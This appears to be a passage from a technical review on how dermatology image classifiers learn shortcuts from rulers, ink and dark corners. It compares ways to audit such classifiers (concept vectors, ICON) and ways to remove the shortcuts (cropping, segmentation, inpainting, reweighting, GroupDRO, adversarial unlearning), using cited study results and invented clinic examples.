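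Concept activation vectors were meant to fix this. Each is a direction in the activations, like the one Pahde and colleagues used to search for rare artefacts. The tester can get it from a probe's weights or, as they recommend, by subtracting the average activations of images without the artefact from those of images with it. She then uses a derivative to check whether a small step in that direction would raise the melanoma score. A common summary is the share of images in which the step would raise the score, where 0.5 means that the artefact has no consistent effect.

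In the two-unit example, a vector pointing exactly along the ruler unit would give the right result, because a step in that direction doesn't change the melanoma score. But suppose most of the labelled ruler images show melanomas. These images will also have higher activations on the border unit, so the difference between the averages will point partly along it, for example (0.5, 0.87). A step of 0.1 in that direction raises the border unit by 0.05 and the melanoma score by 0.1. The same happens in every image, so the artefact gets the maximum score of 1, even though rulers have no effect on the network's melanoma score.

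Related concepts can be hard to separate even when the diagnosis is not involved. Rane and colleagues describe a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties both appear almost entirely in pictures of men. The vectors for the two point in nearly the same direction. When researchers used the necktie vector to alter generated faces, it also added moustaches.

Adebayo and colleagues got better results from concept vectors than from heat maps. The vectors detected the initials and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, and raised no false alarms on clean networks. They did not detect the blurred background, and scores for other concepts did not reveal an artefact that the researchers had not named. Rane and colleagues did find false alarms, in audit images where an artefact was strongly correlated with melanoma. The two results are compatible if such correlations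 were weaker in the first study's images. Someone auditing a classifier for reliance on real rulers should expect strong correlations.

### How ICON divides up a layer

ICON, which Rane and colleagues developed to prevent these false alarms, considers all the labelled concepts at once. It measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept accounts for, given the other concepts and the diagnosis. The calculation takes five steps:

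1. Pass a set of labelled images that played no part in training through the network and record one layer's activations. Put the activations, the concept labels and the diagnoses on a common scale.
2. Find a weighted combination of the concepts and diagnoses and a weighted combination of the activations that vary together as strongly as possible. Statisticians call this partial least squares.
3. Subtract what this pair of combinations accounts for and look for the next pair. Stop when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total shared variation.
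4. Divide the variation that each pair explains among the original concepts and diagnoses, starting with the one that has the largest weight.
5. Add up each concept's shares over all the pairs. Whatever is left of the layer's variation is unexplained.

The shares and the unexplained part always add up to 1, so scores from different layers are comparable.

Step 4 determines how credit is divided when two concepts overlap. As an invented example, suppose a combination of activations has a correlation of 0.8 with rulers and 0.5 with melanoma, and rulers and melanoma have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Rulers come first and explain 0.8² = 64% of the variation. Together the two explain 65.3%, so melanoma gets only the extra 1.3%. In the opposite order, melanoma would get 25% and rulers 40.3%. About 24% of the variation could be credited to either concept, and ICON credits all of it to the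 stronger one.

This rule removes the kind of false alarm in the two-unit example. If a network ignores rulers but its activations have a correlation of 0.8 with melanoma, those activations will still have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with rulers. Once melanoma is accounted for, rulers add nothing, so ICON gives them a score of zero.

This rule can make ICON understate a real shortcut. If the correlation with rulers were 0.5 instead of 0.4, some of the variation would come from rulers, but they would score only 1.3%. Rane and colleagues describe the rule as a convention for reducing false alarms, since the data alone don't determine how to divide shared variation. A low score is therefore less reassuring when the artefact and the diagnosis are strongly correlated in the audit images, and it would help to choose images in which they are not.

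The unexplained share may come from an artefact that is missing from the list, or from a listed one that the network represents in a way a linear method can't detect. It would also include legitimate differences between lesions with the same diagnosis, such as size or colour. A large share means that the list leaves much of the network's behaviour unaccounted for, but it doesn't show what to add.

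### Testing ICON on ISIC images

Rane and colleagues tested the method on the ISIC 2019 training set. They removed the images in which a microscope lens was visible, then inserted an artificial version of that artefact into some of the melanoma images. They trained ten copies of VGG-16, the network that Nauta and colleagues had used, varying the share of melanomas with the artefact from 0% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points. They audited all ten on the same test images, in which 10% of the melanomas had the artefact.

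To measure how much each network relied on the artefact, they compared its accuracy on test images altered in the same way as its training images with its accuracy on unaltered ones. The artefact added 0.2 percentage points to the accuracy of the network trained at 10% and 7.0 points to that of the one trained at 90%. The second figure is an average over all the diagnoses, but only the melanoma images differed, so it implies that the network recognised roughly 60 percentage points more of the melanomas with the artefact.

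ICON's score for the artefact in the network's final output rose from about 0% to 43% over the same ten networks. The 43% is a share of only the variation that the nine artefact labels and nine diagnoses together explained. They left about 42% of the variation in the output unexplained in the network trained at 40%, and about 55% in the clean network. In every earlier layer of both networks, they left about 80% or more unexplained.

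The artefact appeared in the early layers of both networks, as anything visible in the image would. The clean network filtered it out towards the end, while the network trained at 40% kept it through to the output.

In the more demanding test, the researchers checked for false alarms by auditing the clean network on nine sets of images in which the correlation between the artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% of the credit in the last two layers every time. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation and reached 12%, about twice an equal share among the 18 labels. Both versions of the concept vector gave high scores throughout.

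They repeated the test with a timestamp that was not in any of the networks' training images, adding it to images that already contained the lens. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. One version of the concept vector gave it about 9%, and the other gave it anywhere from 0.5% to 11% across nearly identical sets of images.

Rane and colleagues treat zero as the correct score in these tests, because a network can't have learned a shortcut that was absent from its training images. But it can still react to an unfamiliar object, as Nauta and colleagues' retrained network did to pasted patches. Because the lens was artificial, Rane and colleagues could have checked whether zero was correct by comparing the clean network's diagnoses for each melanoma with and without it.

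### Evidence from other images

The researchers also tested ICON on simple computer-generated pictures, where they could calculate each concept's true importance by changing the concept and measuring the effect. In the two layers before the output, ICON assigned 34% and 22% of the total importance to the wrong concepts, compared with 52% and 39% for the best of seven other methods. At the output, it was slightly worse than one of them (15% against 14%). ICON is clearly better than probes at this task, but its scores are still rough estimates.

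In a study of brain scans, the network found a shortcut that nobody had planted. It distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed its output mainly to the person's sex. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but pointed to several health measures as well. When the researchers retrained the network on a group in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so the original network had probably learned mostly to tell men from women. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on rulers could run the same check by retraining it on images in which rulers are equally common beside cancers and benign lesions.

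The main obstacle to using ICON on real rulers is the shortage of labelled examples. In the computer-generated pictures, ICON's error stopped falling at about 250 images, but the concepts there were much more common than rulers are in the labels Rane and colleagues used. Their test set has only about 26 labelled rulers. Wegley and colleagues' masks would raise that to more than 300, enough to run ICON on rulers and then check its result by erasing them from the images.

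## Keeping markers out of images and taking them out afterwards

A developer can stop a classifier from relying on rulers by changing how the classifier is trained or by changing the images. With images, it is easiest to leave rulers out when taking them, because then there is nothing to erase.

### Rules for taking the photographs

The simplest rule is to keep markings out of images that a CNN will analyse, as the Heidelberg group advises in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei accept that this would solve the problem, but they call changing every dermatologist's habits "highly unrealistic" and add that doctors might perform worse without their markers.

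This is a good objection to banning markers, but it is weaker against a rule that lets doctors keep them. Under this rule, doctors would photograph the bare lesion first, then mark or measure it and take a second picture. Only the first picture would go to the classifier. This takes one extra photograph per lesion, and it fails if a patient arrives with another doctor's ink already on the skin or if somebody uploads the wrong file. Doctors wouldn't have to do anything differently for scale bars that software draws onto the picture, because the manufacturer could store the picture without the bar and add the bar only on the screen.

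Alternatively, a clinic can measure every lesion in the same way, whether or not it looks worrying. If the dermatologists in the invented clinic put a ruler in every image, instead of 60% of the malignant ones and 15% of the benign ones, the ruler would show the lesion's size and give no clue to the diagnosis. The benefit is limited to that clinic's images, because once a developer adds images from a clinic that never uses rulers, the ruler shows which clinic took the picture.

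Neither rule helps with images already in archives. Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images* why such images are worth rescuing. National screening databases contain far more scans than researchers could collect themselves, and researchers can link them to registries of what later happened to the patients. A smaller, cleaner collection might contain no examples of a rare disease.

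### Dropping the marked images

The easiest way to clean an archive is to delete every image with a marker. This leaves the remaining images unaltered but can discard a lot of data. *Deep learning-level melanoma detection by interpretable machine learning and imaging biomarker cues* kept 349 of its 668 images. It excluded images with hair or ink, lesions that extended beyond the frame, and ulcerated or raised lesions, among others. It doesn't report how many were excluded because of ink.

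Estimates differ on how much of the ISIC 2019 training set is lost by excluding images with rulers. Yousefzadeh and colleagues set aside 5,704 of the 25,331 images (22.5%) when they screened for rulers, while Wegley and colleagues found rulers in only 13.6%.

Dropping the 240 images with rulers from the invented clinic's data would also remove 120 of the 200 malignant lesions but only 120 of the 800 benign ones. If dermatologists measured the lesions that worried them, the remaining benign images will show the more harmless-looking moles, and the network will train on few difficult ones. A developer who has to drop images could drop unmarked benign ones instead. Removing 600 of the 680 would leave 200 malignant and 200 benign images, with rulers in 60% of each. This breaks the association between rulers and malignancy and keeps every cancer, but it discards most of the benign images.

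Markers can mislead a network even if its training images contained none. Pewton and colleagues trained a network only on images without dark corners, so it could not have learned to associate them with melanoma. It still classified about 99% of 423 non-melanoma images with large dark corners as melanoma. They point out that the most common kind of melanoma is often dark brown or black, so the network may have mistaken the corners for part of a dark lesion. Dropping marked images from the training set is therefore safe only if the classifier will never receive a marked image in use.

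### Cropping

Cropping cuts off the edges of an image, along with any marker there. In the ink study, the researchers cropped the images by hand to focus on the lesion. The program then had a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 97.2% and an AUC of 0.993.

The program did better on the cropped photographs than on unmarked photographs of the same lesions. It raised three false alarms on the 107 cropped nevi, compared with 17 on the unmarked ones, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It may have removed other distractions, or made the lesions more like those in the training images by enlarging them. The study can't separate these effects because it didn't also crop the unmarked photographs.

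Cropping enlarges a lesion because the program then resizes every image to the same dimensions. Suppose a lesion is 100 pixels wide in an image 300 pixels wide. Cropping the image to its central 150 pixels and stretching it back to 300 makes the lesion 200 pixels wide. If a developer crops only the images with rulers, the lesions in them will look larger, and the network can use the difference in size in place of the ruler. Every image needs the same crop to avoid this.

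Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021) found in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* that the effect of cropping depends on the network. They took dermoscopic images from PH2, a Portuguese hospital's collection in which most pictures have black corners, and cropped each picture just enough to remove the corners. They tested networks trained on HAM10000 and others trained on images from the 2017 ISIC challenge, averaging five training runs for each.

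| Training images | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 95.5% | 93.5% | 30.9% | 65.8% |
| ISIC 2017 | 82.0% | 67.5% | 85.4% | 89.4% |

Both kinds of network called fewer lesions malignant after cropping, so Maron and colleagues suspect that both had associated black corners with melanoma. For the HAM10000 networks, the change was almost entirely an improvement. The ISIC networks had apparently relied on the corners to catch some melanomas, which they missed once the corners were gone. The researchers can't rule out that the change in resolution, or the loss of part of a lesion, contributed.

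Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that cropping is slow and expensive because an experienced dermatologist has to do it to avoid losing important parts of the image. Manual cropping is manageable for 130 lesions but not for 25,000.

### Blanking out everything except the lesion

Segmentation automatically removes any marker beside the lesion, including ones that nobody has listed. One network outlines the lesion, the program blanks out everything outside the outline, and a second network classifies what is left.

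Maron and colleagues trained their outlining network on ISIC images with existing outlines. They then trained networks to tell melanomas from nevi, with and without this step, and tested them on 688 images prepared in the same way as the training images. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Test images | HAM10000, whole | HAM10000, segmented | ISIC, whole | ISIC, segmented |
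|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training collection | 89.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% | 77.1% |
| PH2 | 63.2% | 84.4% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Munich and Mannheim | 75.7% | 71.1% | 74.6% | 68.7% |
| All 688 images | 66.7% | 75.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% |

The last row also includes images that each network's counterpart had used as its source. The overall gain for the HAM10000 networks was statistically significant in four of five runs, and the small loss for the ISIC networks was significant in one.

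Segmentation lowered the score on images from the training collection and raised it on PH2, as expected if it removed shortcuts. But it also lowered the score on the images from Munich and Mannheim, where Maron and colleagues suspect the lesions were poorly outlined. The large gain on PH2 may also have little to do with segmentation itself. Cropping the black corners had already raised the balanced accuracy of the HAM10000 networks from 63.2% to 79.6%, about three quarters of the improvement from segmentation.

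The outlines also caused a new problem, because the networks did worse with outlines in a different style from those they had trained on. The ISIC networks had trained on automatic outlines. When the researchers replaced the automatic outlines of the PH2 lesions with a dermatologist's, which should have been at least as good, the networks' specificity fell from 82.4% to 63.2%. The automatic outlines may have smoother edges or include some surrounding skin.

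This sensitivity becomes a shortcut if markers affect the outlines. Attia and Mukherjee describe how this can happen when lesion masks are derived from heat maps. Their maps respond strongly to the sharp edges of a ruler that recurs in the upper right corner of HAM10000 images. Unless they suppress that response, the ruler becomes part of the mask and of every training image made with it. They therefore set the heat to zero in the top 30% and right 40% of each map. This works for that ruler, but it would miss one on the left, and it would remove part of any lesion that reached into the blanked zone.

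Bissoto and colleagues kept the lesion but replaced the background with the pixel-by-pixel average of all the training images, which is less abrupt than a blank. They gave the test images the same background. AUC on ISIC fell from 0.863 to 0.815, but the drop is hard to interpret on its own because the network loses useful information along with the shortcuts.

The AUC fell further on the Atlas, from 0.835 to 0.771, though it should have held up if the network had lost only shortcuts specific to ISIC. The drop may be partly because the Atlas has no expert outlines, so the researchers had to use outlines drawn by a network. In any case, the method reduced accuracy without making the network more reliable on new images.

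They also used a trap set, which splits the data so that artefacts linked to one diagnosis in training are linked to the opposite diagnosis in testing. A network that relies on the artefacts therefore does badly on the test. A small network had an AUC of 0.447 on the original images, worse than chance, and 0.624 with the average background. A larger network improved only from 0.526 to 0.558. Replacing the background weakened the shortcuts but did not remove many of them.

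### Painting over the marker

Inpainting changes fewer pixels than the other methods because it replaces only the ruler. Traditional inpainting methods fill the gap from the edge inwards, calculating each missing pixel from its neighbours, while newer ones use a network trained on images of skin.

Finding the right pixels to remove is difficult. *Supervised Saliency Map Driven Segmentation of the Lesions in Dermoscopic Images* (2017) uses a method designed for hair to remove both hair and ruler marks. The method detects thin structures at several brightness thresholds and combines the results into one mask. Because this mask includes objects that are not hair, a further step is meant to filter them out. Any remaining mistake could erase a fine line inside the lesion, which may be a sign that dermatologists look for.

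Networks do better but still make mistakes. Wegley and colleagues used a network to draw masks, which people then corrected. The network had scored 0.65 on HAM10000 for overlap, which is the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the total area they cover. If the two masks are the same size, this means the network found about 79% of the pixels in the true mask. A few remaining ruler ticks could matter, since Bissoto and colleagues' detector still recognised rulers well with most of the image covered.

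Mikolaj and colleagues compared six ways of filling the holes left by removing markers from fetal ultrasound scans. Their networks sorted the scans into head, abdomen, femur and other views. Many scans carried typed labels and calipers, small marks that show where a clinician measured. Both reveal the view, the calipers because clinicians measure a head differently from a femur. The markers were yellow, so a program could find them by colour. It then covered them with black boxes or random noise, filled them by one of two traditional methods, or used one of two networks to redraw the picture.

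A classifier trained on uncleaned scans with markers was 97.0% accurate on other scans with markers but only 85.6% accurate on scans without them. Training on cleaned scans raised accuracy on scans without markers to between 91.7% and 93.8%. Black boxes gave the lowest of these results, though they still helped despite showing where the calipers had been. A traditional fill and one of the network-based fills tied for the highest. Overall, the traditional fills did as well as the network-based ones or better, perhaps because they don't change the rest of the image.

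None of the six cleaning methods made a significant difference on unmarked scans from another country. The network trained on uncleaned scans was 80.5% accurate on them. Replacing about a quarter of its training scans with unmarked ones raised its accuracy to 84.7%. When the methods were applied to this mixed training set, all six lowered accuracy, two of them significantly. Including some unmarked scans in training seems to have helped more in a new setting than erasing the markers did.

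Pewton and colleagues tested two traditional methods of filling in dark corners. They painted over the corners in the test images but did not retrain their network, which had been trained on images without dark corners. The results below are for the 846 images with large corners, half of them melanomas, except for the last row, which is for images whose corners cover less than 1% of the picture.

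| Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large corners, original | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Large corners, Navier–Stokes fill | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Large corners, Telea fill | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Tiny corners, original | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

With the Telea fill, the network gave about 200 fewer false alarms on this test set but missed about 115 more melanomas. It had detected many of those before only because it classified nearly everything as melanoma. An AUC of 0.68 is still poor, and far below the 0.88 it reached on images without dark corners. The corners don't explain that gap, because the AUC was no better on images with hardly any dark corners. Painting over the large corners seems to have removed most of the harm they did, and the remaining errors have another cause. For small corners, the fills made almost no difference.

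### How erasing leaves a trace

A filled area is usually a little smoother than real skin. If a developer fills only the images that had rulers, these smooth patches will appear exactly where the rulers were. In the invented clinic, half of the 240 edited images are malignant, compared with 10.5% of the unedited ones. These are the same figures as for the ruler, so a network that can detect the patches can use them to predict malignancy as well as it could with the rulers.

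To fix this, the developer makes filled areas equally common in both diagnoses by copying the outlines of rulers onto unmarked benign images, away from the lesions, and filling those areas too. In the invented clinic, 60% of the malignant images have a filled area, so 480 of the 800 benign images need one, which means editing another 360.

To check how visible the fill is, a developer can take images that never had a ruler, fill a ruler-shaped area in a random half of them, and train a network to tell the two halves apart. If the AUC on new images is close to 0.5, the network can't detect the fill. This does not test for leftovers from a real ruler, such as a shadow outside the mask, but enlarging the masks makes these less likely.

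### Markers that lie over the lesion

A ruler that crosses the lesion hides part of it, and no program can recover what the camera did not record. Cropping can't remove such a ruler without cutting into the lesion, and segmentation keeps the part of the ruler inside the lesion's outline. A traditional fill replaces the ruler with a smooth blend of the surrounding colours, which may erase the dots and fine lines that help distinguish a melanoma from a nevus. A generative network can draw convincing dots and lines, but they are not based on the hidden skin. If the network was trained mostly on nevi, it may well draw the features of a nevus, even in a melanoma.

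Bissoto and colleagues say one reason the average background did so little on their trap set is that hair, gel bubbles and even rulers often lie on top of the lesion, where changes to the background don't reach them. They conclude that developers need to deal with bias in the network's features instead of the pixels. If the patient is still available, a new photograph is better than any of these methods.

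### Using the ruler to measure the lesion

Erasing a ruler also erases the only indication of scale in many pictures. Yousefzadeh and colleagues instead use the ruler to convert the size of the lesion from pixels to millimetres. To train their ruler-reading networks, they needed pictures in which they knew the exact position and spacing of the ticks. They made these by pasting pieces of seven ruler designs at random positions onto 19,627 images without rulers, then adding noise and blur and rotating some of the pictures. They did this twice for each image, which gave them 39,254 pictures.

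On average, the estimated scale was wrong by 1.5 pixels per millimetre. At 20 pixels per millimetre, a lesion 120 pixels wide is 6.0 mm across, and an error of that size would give 5.6 or 6.5 mm. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, was 6.6 pixels per millimetre. An error that large would give 4.5 or 9.0 mm for the same lesion, on either side of the 6 mm at which dermatologists become more concerned. Since the root-mean-square error is so much higher than the average error, most estimates must have been good and a few very bad.

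The full system links each image to others from similar patients with similar lesions. It reached an AUC of 0.981, against 0.944 for images alone. With random links it reached only 0.933, so the information used to choose the links helped. But only three of the seven properties that determine the links (area, perimeter and a measure of spread) depend on the ruler, and one of the other four, the source dataset, could itself be a shortcut. The researchers did not report results without these three measurements, which would have shown how much the lesion's size contributed.

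Tests on synthetic rulers don't show whether the method works in a clinic either. Yousefzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate set of real ruler images with expert measurements, and have not verified its performance on other devices or in other clinics. A pasted ruler is flat and in focus with the skin, whereas a real one may tilt, bend or sit closer to the lens than the lesion. According to Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, the Heidelberg group found no statistically significant difference between superimposed and real rulers, but that comparison concerned a classifier's diagnoses, not the spacing of ticks. A few hundred lesions measured by hand would be a much better test.

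Giving a classifier the lesion's size as a separate number can also bring the shortcut back. If only the images with rulers have a size, a missing value shows that there was no ruler. The developer therefore needs to supply a size for every lesion or for none.

### Choosing a method when a quarter of the images have rulers

The invented clinic has rulers in 240 of its 1,000 images. Dropping those images would remove 60% of the cancers. Segmentation would discard the skin around all 1,000 lesions to remove rulers from 240 images, and it would make the classifier depend on how the lesions were outlined. Cropping every image by the same rule is reasonable if the rulers lie along the edges and the lesions are small and central, but many lesions are neither.

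Painting over the rulers is the best first choice for such a dataset, because it keeps nearly all the images and changes the fewest pixels. The developer should balance the painted areas between the diagnoses and leave out images in which the ruler touches the lesion. If there are 20 malignant and 20 benign images like this, leaving them out removes 10% of the cancers. The same program then has to clean every image that the finished classifier receives, unless the clinic sends photographs without markers.

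The case for removing rulers from the images depends on where the rulers come from and how many overlap the lesion, both of which the developer can check beforehand. If most come from a single clinic, the classifier could still identify that clinic from its camera after the rulers are gone. If most overlap the lesion, it makes more sense to leave the images unedited and change the training.

Afterwards, the developer should use unmarked photographs from a clinic that supplied no training data to compare the classifier with one trained on the original images. Mikolaj and colleagues' improvement disappeared on scans from another country, and a test on the developer's own images would not reveal a similar failure.

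## Training a classifier to ignore markers

A developer can also leave the rulers in the images and change the training so that a ruler no longer helps the network reduce its error. The developer can then keep every image, including those in which a ruler crosses the lesion, and the clinic doesn't have to remove rulers from new photographs before using the program.

### Reweighting the images

The simplest method is to count some images more than others. Training normally minimises the average loss, in which every image counts equally. The developer instead multiplies each image's loss by a weight:

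weight = number of images expected if rulers and diagnosis were unrelated ÷ actual number

In the invented clinic, 200 of the 1,000 images are malignant and 240 contain a ruler. If malignancy and rulers were unrelated, 200 × 240 ÷ 1,000 = 48 images would have both. But 120 images have both, so each of those gets a weight of 48 ÷ 120 = 0.4.

| Group | Images | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
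| Malignant, ruler | 120 | 48 | 0.40 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 80 | 152 | 1.90 |
| Benign, ruler | 120 | 192 | 1.60 |
| Benign, no ruler | 680 | 608 | 0.89 |

Images with a ruler now make up 24% of each class by weight, so a program that used only the ruler would have an AUC of 0.5. Instead of weighting the loss, the developer can resample, drawing training images with probabilities proportional to these weights. This has the same effect on average.

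The weights make the data less informative, because the 80 malignant images without a ruler carry 76% of the malignant weight. The 200 malignant images are as informative as about 130 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares). The problem is worse for rare markers. If about 220 of the 260 labelled ruler images in ISIC 2019 show melanomas, each of the other 40 needs a weight of about 5, and a large network can memorise 40 images.

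Reweighting can even create a new shortcut. Suppose again that dermatologists measure three quarters of the worrying lesions and no others, and that half of the worrying lesions are malignant whether or not they have a ruler. Before reweighting, the ruler adds no information for a network that recognises worrying lesions perfectly. After reweighting, the worrying lesions with a ruler count as 48 malignant and 192 benign, a risk of 20%, while those without a ruler count as 76 malignant and about 36 benign, a risk of 68%. The network would learn to give a worrying lesion a lower malignancy score when there is a ruler beside it. Real clinics are less extreme, but a developer should check that adding a ruler to an image doesn't lower a reweighted network's score.

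Weighting cannot help if one of the four groups is empty. The coloured patches that Nauta and colleagues studied never appear beside a malignant lesion, so there are no malignant images with patches to weight.

### Trap sets and training on the worst group

Trap sets amplify a shortcut so that researchers can see whether a remedy works. The invented clinic's images could form one like this:

| | Training | Test |
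|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler | 100 | 20 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 20 | 60 |
| Benign, ruler | 20 | 100 |
| Benign, no ruler | 620 | 60 |

A classifier that detects only rulers has an AUC of 0.90 on the training images and 0.31 on the trap test images. A network that ignores rulers should do much better than that on the trap test, though probably not as well as on an ordinary test. If dermatologists measure the lesions that worry them, benign lesions with rulers will tend to look suspicious and melanomas without rulers will tend to look harmless. In that case, a low score on the trap test is partly due to harder lesions.

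*Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* uses trap sets to test a method called GroupDRO, which takes reweighting further. The researchers divide the images into groups by diagnosis and by which of seven artefacts they contain. That allows 2 × 2⁷ = 256 groups, of which more than 90 had any images. Training then minimises

largest over all groups of (average loss in the group)

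in place of the average over all images. If the average loss is 0.2 for benign lesions without a ruler and 0.9 for benign lesions with one, training concentrates on the lesions with a ruler until some other group has the highest loss. A network that treats rulers as a sign of cancer can't do well by this measure, because it will always have a high loss on benign lesions with rulers.

The researchers trained on 12,360 images from ISIC 2019. They could adjust the strength of the trap, and at its strongest the correlation between rulers and melanoma was 0.35 in the training set and −0.34 in the test set.

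| Training | Test images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 0.58 |
| Suppressing the strongest features | Original | 0.59 |
| GroupDRO | Original | 0.68 |
| Ordinary | Background replaced | over 0.72 |
| GroupDRO | Background replaced | 0.74 |

The method in the second row needs no artefact labels. At each step, it zeroes the features that contribute most to the answer, to encourage the network to learn others. It made almost no difference.

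For the last two rows, the researchers replaced the background of each test image with random noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the frame. This helped the ordinary network more than training with GroupDRO did, and it required no retraining. The ordinary network must have learned useful features of the lesions, even though the markers outweighed them when both were visible.

### Adversarial unlearning

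Weights change how much each image counts. Adversarial unlearning acts on the network's features, and tries to remove the information about rulers from them. The network has three parts:

- a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers;
- a diagnosis head, which uses those numbers to estimate the probability of cancer;
- a marker head, which uses the same numbers to estimate the probability that the image contains a ruler.

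The marker head trains normally and gets better at finding rulers. The extractor trains to help the diagnosis head and hinder the marker head. After training, the developer discards the marker head.

Gradient reversal trains the extractor to hinder the marker head. In ordinary training, the program calculates how fast the loss rises as each number in the network increases, then moves the number in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose that increasing one number in the extractor raises the diagnosis loss at a rate of 0.5 and the marker loss at a rate of 2. To improve both answers, the program would add the two rates and decrease the number. Gradient reversal multiplies the marker's rate by a negative factor before it reaches the extractor. With a factor of −0.3, the marker's rate becomes −0.6 and the total is −0.1, so the program increases the number slightly. This makes rulers harder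 to detect but slightly worsens the diagnosis.

### The losses of two methods

Kim and colleagues published "Learning Not to Learn" (LNTL) in 2019. In the form that Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei give, its objective has three terms, each averaged over the training images:

*D* + λ*N* − μ*M*

*D* is the usual diagnosis loss, and *M* is the same kind of loss for the marker head, −ln of the probability that it gives to the correct answer about the ruler. λ and μ are positive numbers that set how much the other two terms count. If *Q* is the marker head's probability that there is a ruler, then

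*N* = *Q* ln *Q* + (1 − *Q*) ln(1 − *Q*)

Training adjusts the extractor and the diagnosis head to make the whole expression small, and the marker head to make it large, mainly by reducing the marker head's own loss *M*. *N* is lower when *Q* is 0.5 (−0.69) than when *Q* is 0.9 (−0.33), so training also pushes the extractor towards features that keep *Q* near 0.5.

This second term is there because the reversed gradient alone trains the extractor to make the marker head wrong, and the head is most wrong when it confidently predicts no ruler in every image that has one. Features that produce this result still contain all the information about rulers, since the head would only have to flip its predictions to be right.

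"Turning a Blind Eye" (TABE), by Alvi and colleagues, avoids the reversed gradient. Its total loss is

*D* + *M* + α*C*

where *D* and *M* are as before, α is a positive number, and *C* is the confusion loss:

*C* = −½ ln *Q* − ½ ln(1 − *Q*)

With *n* possible answers about the marker instead of two, *C* is the average of −ln of all *n* probabilities. With two answers, *C* is 0.69 when *Q* is 0.5 and 1.20 when *Q* is 0.9 or 0.1, so it is smallest when the marker head gives both answers equal probability. Since a marker head can't reduce *M* and *C* together, training alternates between reducing *M* alone and reducing *D* + α*C*. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also tested a hybrid, CLGR, which combines the confusion loss with a reversed gradient.

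When rulers and cancer are correlated, both methods can remove diagnostic information along with the marker. Suppose the invented clinic had features that contained the correct diagnosis and nothing about rulers. The marker head could still use the diagnosis to predict rulers better than chance, because half of the images with a ruler are malignant, compared with 10.5% of the others. Its AUC would be ½ + (0.50 − 0.105) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.70. To lower that AUC to 0.5, the extractor would have to degrade the diagnostic information. Training with the weights from the first table avoids this conflict because it makes rulers and cancer unrelated.

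Even if the marker head fails to detect markers, the extractor's features may still contain information about them. The head may be too simple to find it, or its training may have lagged behind the extractor's. To check, a developer should freeze the finished extractor and train a new ruler detector on its features.

### Two tests of unlearning

Bissoto and colleagues applied LNTL to skin lesions in 2020. They used two standard CNNs, the 18-layer ResNet18 and the 152-layer ResNet152, and attached seven marker heads to each, one for every artefact on their list. They first trained each network on the diagnosis for 100 passes through the data, then for another 100 with the marker heads and a reversal factor of 0.3. They trained on one half of a trap set and tested on the other half and on the Atlas's dermoscopic images and ordinary clinical photographs.

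| Network | Remedy | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet18 | Average background | 0.624 | 0.705 | not tested |
| ResNet18 | Unlearning | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| ResNet152 | Unlearning | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |
| Inception v4 | None | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |

Unlearning raised ResNet18 from worse than chance to roughly chance on the trap test, but replacing the background gave a far better result. On the dermoscopic Atlas images, however, unlearning raised the AUC by 0.038, while replacing the background lowered it by 0.017. A developer who ran only one of these tests would have picked a different remedy depending on which test it was.

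The ResNet152 result is hard to interpret because the researchers did not report an untreated ResNet152. Their claim that the largest improvement was on clinical photographs is true only if the ResNet152 (0.701) is compared with the Inception network (0.634). In the one like-for-like comparison, the gain on clinical photographs was 0.024, smaller than the gain on dermoscopic images.

They also tried a larger dataset, deeper marker heads and attaching the heads later in the network, but none of these helped. They concluded that the available methods were not ready for skin-lesion networks.

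Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei reached a more favourable conclusion two years later by treating ink and rulers separately. For the ruler experiment, they deliberately skewed their ISIC training images by removing every benign image with a ruler and adding 18 randomly altered copies of each malignant image with one. They then pasted rulers onto the unmarked photographs of the Heidelberg group's 130 lesions and tested each network on both versions. The figures are averages over six training runs, with standard deviations, and the accuracies use a threshold of 0.5.

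| Method | AUC, plain | AUC, rulers | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 ± 0.000 | 0.831 ± 0.022 | 96.1% ± 0.9 | 68.2% ± 5.7 |
| LNTL | 0.997 ± 0.001 | 0.874 ± 0.031 | 95.4% ± 1.3 | 77.8% ± 4.6 |
| TABE | 0.992 ± 0.002 | 0.938 ± 0.017 | 95.5% ± 0.9 | 83.5% ± 3.0 |
| CLGR | 0.999 ± 0.010 | 0.958 ± 0.018 | 96.3% ± 0.5 | 89.9% ± 0.2 |

Adding rulers increased the untreated network's errors from about 5 to 41 of the 130 lesions. With CLGR, errors rose from 5 to 13, so unlearning prevented roughly three quarters of the added errors. Reweighting couldn't have achieved this, because the skewed training set had no benign images with rulers to weight more heavily.

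In their ink experiment, LNTL performed best, raising the AUC on inked lesions from 0.902 to 0.957, compared with 0.949 for CLGR and 0.917 for TABE. A developer who chose LNTL for its results on ink would have chosen the least effective method for rulers.
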